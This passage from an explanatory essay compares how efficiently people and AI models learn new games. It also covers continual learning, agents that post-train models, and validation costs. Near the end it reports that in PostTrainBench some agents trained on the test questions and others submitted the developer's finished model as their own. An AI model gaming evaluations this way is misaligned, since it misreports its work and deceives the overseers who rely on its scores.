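| DDQN | 1,474 | 1,580 | 23,940 | 4,657 | 28% |

DDQN, a descendant of the Frostbite network, needed more than 60 times as many steps as people. EMPA is a program with a built-in list of the rules that such games can have, so it only has to work out which ones apply. EfficientZero, another reinforcement learner, had a median of only 173 steps, but that figure seems to leave out its practice on three easier levels that the researchers designed for it. When they counted this practice, its results were at least as far from the human ones as DDQN's were.

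The median step counts can mislead because they cover only the levels a learner won. A weak model that wins only a few easy levels will therefore look fast. Qwen3.5-9B looks faster than people, but it won only 12 of 108 levels. The human figures are limited too, because people had 60 seconds on each level, so someone who would have won after two minutes counts as a failure.

The share of levels won also depends on which levels are counted. In the main text, DeepSeek V3.2 won 65% of levels and people won 75%, but in an appendix the model won 87% and people won 76%. The figures probably differ because models had to win a level twice in a row before moving on, so a model that got stuck never saw the later levels. The main text counts those levels as failures, and the appendix seems to leave them out. If the appendix counted them, its 80% for Qwen3.5-9B on Bait would mean at least 14 wins out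 of 18, more than that model had in all the games together.

Neither count is quite fair. People moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, so they got to try every level. The 65% understates what the model might have done on levels it never reached, while the 87% leaves out many of the later levels, which tend to be harder. The best models probably came close to people but did not clearly match them. They did well on Bait and Zelda but much worse than people on some other games, such as Lemmings, in which the player guides a line of walking creatures to safety.

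The models had some help. They received each object's colour and position as text, so they didn't have to interpret a picture. Their instructions also described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering the rules, but didn't state the rules. The hints were not always necessary. In one run with minimal instructions, DeepSeek V3.2 first had to work out which object it controlled. It guessed, moved up, saw that the dark blue square had moved, and went on to win the level.

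Written reasoning mattered a lot, even in such simple games. When the researchers switched off the models' reasoning and kept only past observations and actions, DeepSeek V3.2's share of levels won fell from 65% to 18%. The reasoning let the model form and revise a theory of the game, which plausibly explains why it needed so few steps.

People were still better at using what they had discovered. When they won the same level again, they took a median of 32 steps, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when their own notes described a shorter one. Larger Qwen models did this less often, and the DeepSeek models almost never did.

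### A hundred popular games

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, February 2026) had reported a much larger human lead. A language model wrote simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, and people tested and corrected them. Then 106 people each played ten of the games, for two minutes per game, and seven models played all 100. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

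The 8.5% figure is a geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to very low scores. The models scored almost nothing on 30% to 40% of the games and typically 10% to 30% of the human median on the rest. If a model scores 25% of the human median on 65 games and 1% on another 35, its geometric mean is 25^0.65 × 1^0.35, or about 8%, while its ordinary average is about 17%. Humans lead by a wide margin on either measure, but the models scored close to 8.5% on few individual games.

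Unlike the contest of Botos and colleagues, this one used models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and required them to read screenshots. Reaction time was probably not the main problem, because the game paused after every second of play while the model chose its next keys, and the models did about as badly on slow puzzles as on the whole collection. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or discovering hidden rules.

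The games were also less new to the people than to the models. Anyone who has played games on a phone has probably played one that involves matching three tiles or jumping between platforms. The models had read about such games and received a description of each one, but may have had little practice playing them. The result is therefore good evidence that people with ordinary experience outplayed those models, but weaker evidence about how fast either group learns something unfamiliar.

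These test results are also out of date. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists several models newer than any tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. On another set of new games, scores changed completely within six months.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

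The ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency as well as completion, so a model that takes many actions to finish a level gets less credit than one that needs few. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

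ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the test's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The human baseline leaves out people who gave up or failed on a level, so it is harder to match than the median of everyone who tried.

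The two harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes that the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, and when the record grows too long, it uses OpenAI's compaction feature to summarise earlier material. The table shows Astra's scores at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

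| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting made little difference. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also cost less to run, because it did not have to work out the same game repeatedly.

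OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier version of the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest records once the records exceeded 175,000 characters in total. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old records instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings, so it has an interest in the result, but ARC Prize also found a large difference in its own tests of Astra.

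The harness accounts for only part of the rise since March. On the official harness, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, while Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. A like-for-like comparison gives a gain of 55 points from Sol to Astra, and the better harness adds another 37.

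Which score to use depends on the question. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter is the closer match to a human player, who remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. Its settings are general ones OpenAI uses in its ordinary products, so they contain no knowledge of these games and need no new engineering for each one. A company that installs a model with the wrong settings could lose much of the model's ability to learn on the job.

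With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even after they could finish the games. Machines therefore no longer always need far more practice than people to learn a new game.

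It is unclear how new these games were to Astra. Anyone can play 25 of the public games, and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar ones. The scored games are not public, but outsiders don't know what Astra practised on. Even if it trained on similar games, applying that training to the scored games would still be a form of transfer if their rules were different.

### Stealing a colleague's lunch

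When a game has familiar rules, a model can succeed by recalling them. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Learn2Play Bench* with 20 new text games whose rules are unusual or go against common sense. In one, an office worker gets promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. The player chooses from a list of actions, reads what happens, and gets a score at the end of each episode. Most games have five episodes, and the five hardest have ten.

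Scores are scaled so that 100 is roughly the best known result for each game. The table shows the best score across episodes, the average score, and the gain from early to late episodes. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are programming harnesses that also let a model keep notes and run calculations.

| Player | Best | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
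| Five best people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| All people | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

The paper correctly reports, as its main finding, that top human players reach higher peak scores than any agent. But each top player was the best of 21 to 30 people in that game, and may be a different person in each game. Choosing the best of a group raises the score even when everyone is equally good. If the scores of 25 people differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the top score will on average be almost 30 points above the group's mean. The agents had no such advantage, because each one's figure averages the best scores from three separate trials.

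The average of all players, which appears only in the appendix, is a better guide to how an ordinary person would do. Of the 11 models run in OpenCode, 10 beat that average. The strongest agents also had higher average scores than the best people, because they repeated successful strategies more reliably.

The human average may be a little low for other reasons. The players were college students, and some seem to have lost interest even though they could earn a bonus for the highest scores. In Model Auditor, where players test a machine to predict its output, one of the two top scorers made 40 tests in the first episode and none in the fifth. That player may have been bored or confident. The agents could also write programs to work out the machine's rules, while the people could not use code or AI tools.

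Li and colleagues suggest that the best human players win by exploring more. In games that stay the same, the top three players' consecutive attempts differed more than the agents' did. After a setback, these players set a new personal record on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. But the human figure comes from only 39 setbacks, and the researchers chose these players for their high peak scores, which makes new records more likely. Individual runs support the idea better. In GemForge, where players combine ingredients to make gems, one agent concluded from a few failures that it could not make more valuable gems, and then kept repeating earlier recipes.

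The harness made a large difference here too. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 74.5 to 81.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. In Codex, Sol came within two points of Astra's score in OpenCode. Li and colleagues attribute these gains to developers fitting models and harnesses to each other, though they did not test that explanation separately.

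How an agent stores its experience also matters. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier episodes beat five simple alternatives, most of which turned the record into lessons, rules or workflows. A rule written too early can block further learning. In one GemForge run, an agent tried a single combination of advanced gems and then instructed itself to avoid all such combinations. With Claude Opus 5, however, two methods that drew lessons from past episodes scored higher than the full record, so raw records may not always be better.

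### New faces, same rules

In half of the games, the characters, menus or layouts change between episodes while the rules stay the same. To see how these changes affect performance, Li and colleagues also ran the same games without them. The table shows how many points agents gained per episode.

| Agent | Same details | Changing details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
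| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Claude Sonnet 5 learned less than half as fast when the details changed, while Claude Opus 5 slowed much less. Shortcut features may explain the difference, judging from the logs. In Poisoner, the player offers dishes to a king and has to work out his tastes. An agent that remembers "the first dish on the menu" has learned a shortcut feature that fails when the menu changes. In one run, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish even though the king had sometimes refused it. In another, Claude Opus 5 worked out which properties the king liked and picked suitable dishes from new menus.

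GPT-5.6 Sol lost about half its speed in OpenCode and none in Codex, so the model is not the only cause of this weakness. The slopes should be compared cautiously, because an agent that starts with a high score has less room to improve. The researchers also did not test people on the version with unchanging details. Gick and Holyoak's students often missed a familiar solution in an unfamiliar story, so people might also slow down when the details change.

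### What should count as practice?

All of these tests count only the experience a player gets in the new game. On that count, the best models of 2026 are close to people or ahead of them. But a model has already trained on trillions of words, and a person has lived for decades. One way to include this is to spread the preparation over all the tasks that benefit from it:

experience per task = *P*/*N* + *t*

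*P* is the preparation, *N* is the number of new tasks that draw on it, and *t* is the practice on the task itself. The Frostbite network had no preparation, so all 924 hours of its training count as *t*. Today's models have a small *t* but an enormous *P*.

Much depends on *N*, the number of new tasks. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion words and its copies then take on a billion new tasks. That is 10,000 words per task. If a person reads and hears 100 million words and takes on 10,000 new tasks in a lifetime, that is also 10,000 words per task. The figures are invented, but they show how copying can make up for very inefficient learning, since all the copies benefit from one training run while each person has to learn separately.

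For a buyer, *t* matters most. The farm cooperative from the earlier example cares about how many local cases its assistant needs before it gives good advice, not how many web pages it was trained on. A scientist who wants to know whether machines learn as efficiently as people has to include *P*. The tests show that models now need as little practice as people on some new games, but this may be the result of more preparation, without any improvement in how well they learn from each example.

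Botos and colleagues see a similar difficulty in their own comparison. They cannot control for what the models learned from secret training data, and they point out that the other systems also had advantages, such as EMPA's built-in list of rules.

Some people would also count evolution as part of human preparation, since it gave babies eyes, a memory and perhaps a basic sense of objects. But what evolution passes on must fit in the genome, which has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it holds at most two bits, and the whole genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, roughly as much as 100 million words of plain English. Much of that concerns parts of the body other than the brain. Evolution could therefore supply good inductive biases but hardly a large store of facts. A fair comparison would then also include the decades researchers spent trying out architectures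 and training methods, because that search supplied the machine's inductive biases.

The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, limits its main entries to 100 million words of training text, on the grounds that a 13-year-old has heard or read no more than that. A model trained on 10 trillion words uses 100,000 times as many. The limit lets the competition measure what models learn from a human amount of language.

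Word count is still a doubtful measure of how much experience a person or machine has learned from. A 13-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day has also spent about 66,000 hours looking, listening and handling things, and most language models have had no comparable experience. Children also choose much of their experience, for example by dropping a cup to see what happens or asking what a word means. Large models, though, learn far more facts than any teenager knows, in dozens of languages, so some of their extra text gives them extra knowledge. A fair comparison of word counts would require people and machines that had learned the same things.

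The comparison changes when it is measured in time or money. In AI GameStore, the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people, mostly because they reasoned before each move. In ARC-AGI-3, people were also cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Astra's run with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning cost $17,332, enough to pay for about 1,350 human attempts, which is far more than the number of games in the test. However, prices for running models tend to fall, while people's time does not get cheaper.

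Even the best result on games is limited evidence of performance at work. ARC Prize notes that its games are closed and predictable and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A player who makes a mistake sees the effect at once and can start again, whereas an agronomist may wait weeks to see whether her advice about mildew worked, and even then a change in the weather may explain the result.

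## Can AI systems take over the work of adapting themselves?

A poor zero-shot score on the second farm would matter much less if AI systems could do the adapting, because redeployment could then become cheap. The crop-disease model could keep learning while growers use it, as a new agronomist does. Or an AI agent could do the engineers' work of collecting examples, training the model and testing it.

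### Why new training overwrites old skill

The simplest way to let a model learn after deployment is to keep training it on the data it receives. But this tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data makes a network worse at tasks it could already do.

Suppose a model predicts the percentage of yield a tomato plant will lose. It adds one weight if the leaves have spots and another if they are yellow. On the first farm, sick plants have both signs and lose 5%, and the model has learned a weight of 2 for spots and 3 for yellowing. On the second farm, sick plants have only spots and lose 4%. Training on the second farm alone raises the weight for spots to 4 but leaves the weight for yellowing at 3, because no plant there is yellow. The model now predicts a loss of 7% for the first farm's sick plants instead of 5%. Weights of 4 and 1 would be right on both farms, but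 the second farm's data gives no reason to lower the weight for yellowing.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) groups the usual remedies into replaying old examples, penalising changes to weights that matter for old tasks, and adding capacity for new tasks. In the tomato example, replaying a few of the first farm's plants during the new training would lead the model to 4 and 1. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that even a small proportion of old data greatly reduces forgetting in language models. But a company that buys a model rarely has its original training data, so the same paper proposes a method that generates the text to replay.

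Some of the best recent results come from a method that needs no old data. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models during training to find where forgetting happens. A model stores an output embedding for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is a list of numbers that helps determine how likely the token is to come next. Forgetting was concentrated in the embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new text. When a token never appears in the new text, the model gets only evidence that the token is unlikely, which would explain why its embedding drifts.

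Han and colleagues then changed one line of the optimiser, the part of the training procedure that sets how far each weight moves. Without replay, this removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, and it didn't harm the new learning. With replay, it removed 79.8% in one setting, a Qwen model trained on Korean. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters. The change probably helps less when new documents use familiar words in new ways, because most of the model's vocabulary still appears in them.

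"Forgotten" is also hard to define. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on invented facts, one at a time. Whichever training method they used, whether the model kept an earlier fact depended on the data used to teach later ones. But even when the model stopped giving the right answer, its probabilities still showed traces of the fact. Some forgotten skills may therefore be easier to restore than to learn from scratch, though the experiment tested only single facts.

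### Add-on weights, temporary training and notes

Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. LoRA, a common method, adds the product of two thin tables of numbers, *B* and *A*, to a table of frozen weights *W*:

new weights = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 8 columns wide and *A* is 8 rows high, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Switching off the addition restores the old model exactly, so the crop-disease company could keep a separate addition for each farm. But training one farm's addition doesn't improve the others, and a single addition trained on one farm after another can also lose what it learned from earlier farms.

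Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, tried to get the benefits of both. Their method freezes the model and learns small changes to its internal representations. Similar tasks share a change, and a penalty keeps each new task close to what the shared change already does. Each task also gets a small private part that later tasks can't overwrite. They report less forgetting and better overall performance than strong LoRA-based methods. However, freezing most of a model doesn't always prevent forgetting. Before applying their fix, Han and colleagues saw forgetting rise 23-fold when the output layer could also change during LoRA training.

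Test-time training changes the model's weights temporarily. The model trains briefly on a few examples of the current task, such as ten labelled leaves from the second farm, gives its answer, and then discards the new weights. This protects old skills, but the model has to train again for the next task and doesn't build up experience over months.

Written memory lets a system adapt without training. *DYNA* (2026) stores new information in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts outside the model, so the model's weights never change. The most striking result for written memory is still GPT-6 Astra's 36-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 from a better harness, but Learn2Play Bench showed that writing down a rule too early can block learning.

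Notes work less well when the tasks keep changing. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Compressing the record saved computation but didn't make the model much better at learning new tasks. The paper concludes that some changes in the world require updating the model's weights, while outside records are enough for others. A new list of permitted chemicals is easy to write down and look up, but the exact look of an unfamiliar lesion is much harder to put into a note.

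### Is learning on the job the missing ability?

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks this weakness limits the economic use of AI more than a lack of intelligence does. He wrote in June 2025 that he had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast, for instance to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and he rated the models' work five out of ten. His human editors also had faults at first, but they noticed small things, learned what his audience liked, and became very good.

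Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending a student away after her first mistake and giving notes on what went wrong to another beginner, who then has to play the piece. Better notes would not solve the problem, because people learn an instrument by trying, listening and adjusting. A model picks up Patel's taste during a session but loses it when the session ends. Even when Claude Code had a summary to work from, it would sometimes undo an improvement the two had worked out together because the summary omitted the reason for it.

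The disagreement leads to different forecasts for jobs. An Anthropic researcher said on Patel's podcast that white-collar work would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because companies could collect data on one task after another. Patel estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stalled. He gave even odds to a model doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and to one learning any white-collar job as well as a person does by 2032.

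Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people may learn on the job in much the same way as reinforcement learning, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thought models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but that these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that an AI could run the training. For most useful work, he expected other weaknesses to matter more than poor learning on the job.

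One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, agreed with much of Patel's account but gave AI a 50% chance of learning on the job by the end of 2028. That person expects AI systems that program to speed up AI research, so an advance that seems likely in 2032 could arrive four years earlier. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, attributes Patel's trouble with the tools to limited practice. That may explain some of it, but the hours a skilled user spends setting up the tools are also manual adaptation.

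By December 2025, Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be progress, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Results from the games in the previous section have since weakened part of his case, because leading models now learn unfamiliar rules over several attempts, and summaries can preserve what they learned. But those games last only a few episodes, while Patel's example was an editor who improves over six months.

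The evidence on taxes is also mixed. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with a total of 1,789 files. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of its attempts. An attempt must meet 95% of the grader's criteria to pass, so a model can do most of an assignment correctly and still fail. Some assignments, such as those on estates and international taxation, are harder than a small business's return, but Patel's bet also includes finding missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. The result suggests that his 2028 date was not obviously too cautious, but it is little evidence of whether the missing ability is learning.

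### Agents that train other models

Greenblatt's suggestion depends on AI agents being able to train models. MLE-bench, published in 2024, was an early test of related skills, based on machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. In 2026 researchers moved on to testing whether agents could train language models.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents could improve a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. In each run, an agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on one test, such as school arithmetic or health advice. It could search the web but received no starter code or training data. The researchers used four small base models and seven tests, and compared the agents' scores with those of the versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions.

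In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's ability to write short Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove the test problems, and began training on 203,178 examples. The training timed out after almost six hours. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, fixed a problem with a missing file, and trained again with 30,000. The model's score rose from zero to 37.3%. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62, and the processor cost up to about $30.

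Agents have improved a lot since that paper appeared in March. The table combines its results with those of two November papers, *TrainExplorer* (2026) and *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how much of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version the agent closed, calculated from unrounded scores.

| Agent | Test version | Untrained | Trained by agent | Developer's version | Distance covered |
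|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four models, seven tests | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four models, seven tests | 7.5 | 36.2 | 51.1 | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | Four models, seven tests | 7.5 | 39.0 | 51.1 | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One model, six tests | 15.5 | 50.8 | 61.2 | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One model, six tests | 15.5 | 53.7 | 61.2 | 83% |

The March result was weaker than it looks. The untrained models averaged 18.1 when their prompts contained a few worked examples, and Opus 4.6's ten hours of training beat that by only about five points. The later agents are well ahead of that 18.1 baseline. The last two rows use a newer version of the test that leaves out function calling, on which agents had done especially well, so their percentages are not strictly comparable with the others.

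Agents can beat a model's developers on narrow targets. One agent raised a Gemma model to 89% on function calling, where Google's version scored 67%. The models that Fable 5.1 trained also scored higher than the developer's version on writing, health advice and programming, though they scored only 25% on competition mathematics, compared with the developer's 53%. But the developers wanted one model that could do many tasks, while the agents trained a separate copy for each test. PostTrainBench doesn't measure how much worse each copy became at other tasks. Such losses may not matter for a leaf classifier, but they would for an assistant that also has to write clear advice.

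Agents also tend to stick with their first plan. TrainExplorer gives them a library drawn from over 300 research papers and changes one part of the training procedure at a time, so agents can tell what helped. Agents using it switched strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. With the same language model, the score rose from 31.7 to 39.0.

Zheng and colleagues instead trained an agent to get better at training models. They collected 350 complete records of agents doing this work, including their mistakes, and fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on them. Its score rose from 36.6 to 45.6, and to 48.2 when the training skipped messages linked to poor decisions. Some records contained material related to the programming test, but that test contributed only about half a point of the 11.7-point gain.

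*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents larger jobs, including training a language model from scratch and building the software that runs one for many users. A score of 1 means that an agent matched systems built by human experts, on average across six tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.25, and the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Opus 5.5 beat the human system on five tasks and came very close on the sixth. It would have scored 1.14 without one task, on which it scored 82% above the human system. Using the model cost $425, but each agent's evaluation also took around 350 hours on advanced processors.

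### Practice worlds for four dollars

Agents also need tasks to practise on. Companies pay people hundreds of dollars or more for a single training task, as the section on reinforcement learning described. *AutoEnv* (2025) generates whole environments automatically, for $4.12 each on average. Seven language models earned between 12% and 49% of the possible reward on a set of 36 of these environments, with 358 levels. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) similarly generates practice tasks for agents that train models.

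At that price, $1 million would pay for over 240,000 environments. But this variety did not produce a learner that can cope with any environment. AutoEnv tested eight ways of learning from experience, such as revising the agent's instructions, and the gain from any one of them fell quickly as the number of environments grew. Different environments seem to need different ways of learning, so a person or an agent still has to choose among them. A generated environment is also useful to the farm cooperative only if it resembles the cooperative's work, and a generator without access to the cooperative's spraying records can't ensure that.

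### Engineering and open questions

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work.

An independent test had less favourable results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computation to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

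Two papers are a very small sample, and Opus 5.5 came out after the study. The results don't contradict Anthropic's figure, because an agent can lead a well-defined piece of work inside a company without being able to take on an open question alone. Engineering may often be enough for redeployment, as when a classifier needs routine fine-tuning on images of new leaves. Finding out why the classifier still fails can be closer to research, since the cause might be the camera, the agronomist's labels, a new disease, or several of these.

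### What people still have to supply

All the agents that trained models successfully had a score to raise. In *Athanor* (2026), four copies of Opus 5.5 worked as a team for 104 hours to raise a model's score on a set of tests as high as possible. Their goal fit in one sentence because the tests already defined success. The farm cooperative has no such tests at first. Its managers would have to decide how many false alarms are worth one early detection of blight, and whether advice that saves a crop but upsets a buyer counts as good. An agent could propose answers, but the cooperative would bear the consequences.

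Agents also can't train on data they don't have. They can write to growers for photographs and fill in permission forms, but a person with authority has to grant the permission. Some knowledge isn't recorded anywhere, like the poaching attacks that only the Indian patrollers knew about. An agent can interview people to learn it, but this takes their time.

The most stubborn cost is validation, the work of showing that the adapted system is safe to use. Suppose the cooperative wants to be 95% confident that its assistant gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of cases. It needs about 300 varied cases without a single dangerous answer, because a system with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of getting through that many. In general, for a failure rate *p*, the number is roughly

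cases needed = 3 / *p*

If an agronomist takes 20 minutes to check each case, 300 cases take 100 hours. To show an error rate below 0.1%, she would need to check about 3,000 cases, which would take 1,000 hours. The checking would take this long whether an engineer adapted the model in six months or an agent did it overnight.

Suppose adaptation costs $60,000 and validation $40,000. If agents cut the cost of adaptation by 99%, the total falls by 59%, from $100,000 to $40,600. If the cooperative then retrains the model every month and fully validates it each time, it will spend $487,200 a year. A model that learns continuously is even harder to validate, because growers may no longer be using the version that passed the test.

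Test scores can also become less trustworthy when an agent can easily make many versions of a model. Suppose an agent produces 100 versions of the leaf classifier, each 80% accurate, and tests them all on the same 200 leaves. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 87% by luck. The cooperative would have to test that version on new leaves to find out that it was no better than the others. Agents may also cheat. In PostTrainBench, some trained on the test questions, and others downloaded the developer's finished model and submitted it. Somebody therefore has to check how an agent reached its score.

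AI can reduce the work in parts of validation, for example by searching for cases that are likely to cause mistakes or by preparing them for the agronomist. Labelled cases can also be reused for several rounds if agents never have access to them. But a model that checks another may rely on the same shortcut feature, and then both will give the same wrong answer. Hospitals also have to wait for cases to occur, and more computation can't shorten that wait for a small hospital with 110 sepsis cases a year.

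### How fast would AI spread?

Forecasts of AI's economic effects depend heavily on how much of this work remains manual. In the earlier example of 150 engineers who need 20 years to serve 2,000 businesses, each business takes 18 months of one engineer's time. If agents reduce that to six months, the same staff could finish in under seven years. At one month per business, they could finish in a little over a year.

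If adaptation stays mostly manual, AI is likely to spread one domain at a time. Large companies would adopt it first, and small hospitals or bakeries would wait for a supplier that serves their whole industry. Better models would help in each domain, but organizations would still have to wait for engineers to adapt them.

Learning on the job could speed up adaptation much more. Patel points out that copies of a model could pool what they learn, so that one system in effect learns every job at once. He expects this to make AI far more valuable even if models stop improving in other ways. But clients may forbid a supplier to share what a model learned from their records, and training on thousands of jobs at once would test the remedies for forgetting much more severely than any experiment described here. Greenblatt adds that learning from few examples might take so much computation that the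 gains come slowly. Patel expects the ability to arrive in stages, and he doesn't expect the first company that makes some progress to gain a runaway lead.

Deployment would also be faster in some domains than in others. An assistant that drafts marketing emails could spread almost as fast as companies sign up for it, because a manager can read each draft before sending it. Even if a sepsis alarm adapted itself to a new hospital overnight, the hospital would still have to wait until it had seen enough patients to know whether the alarm works.
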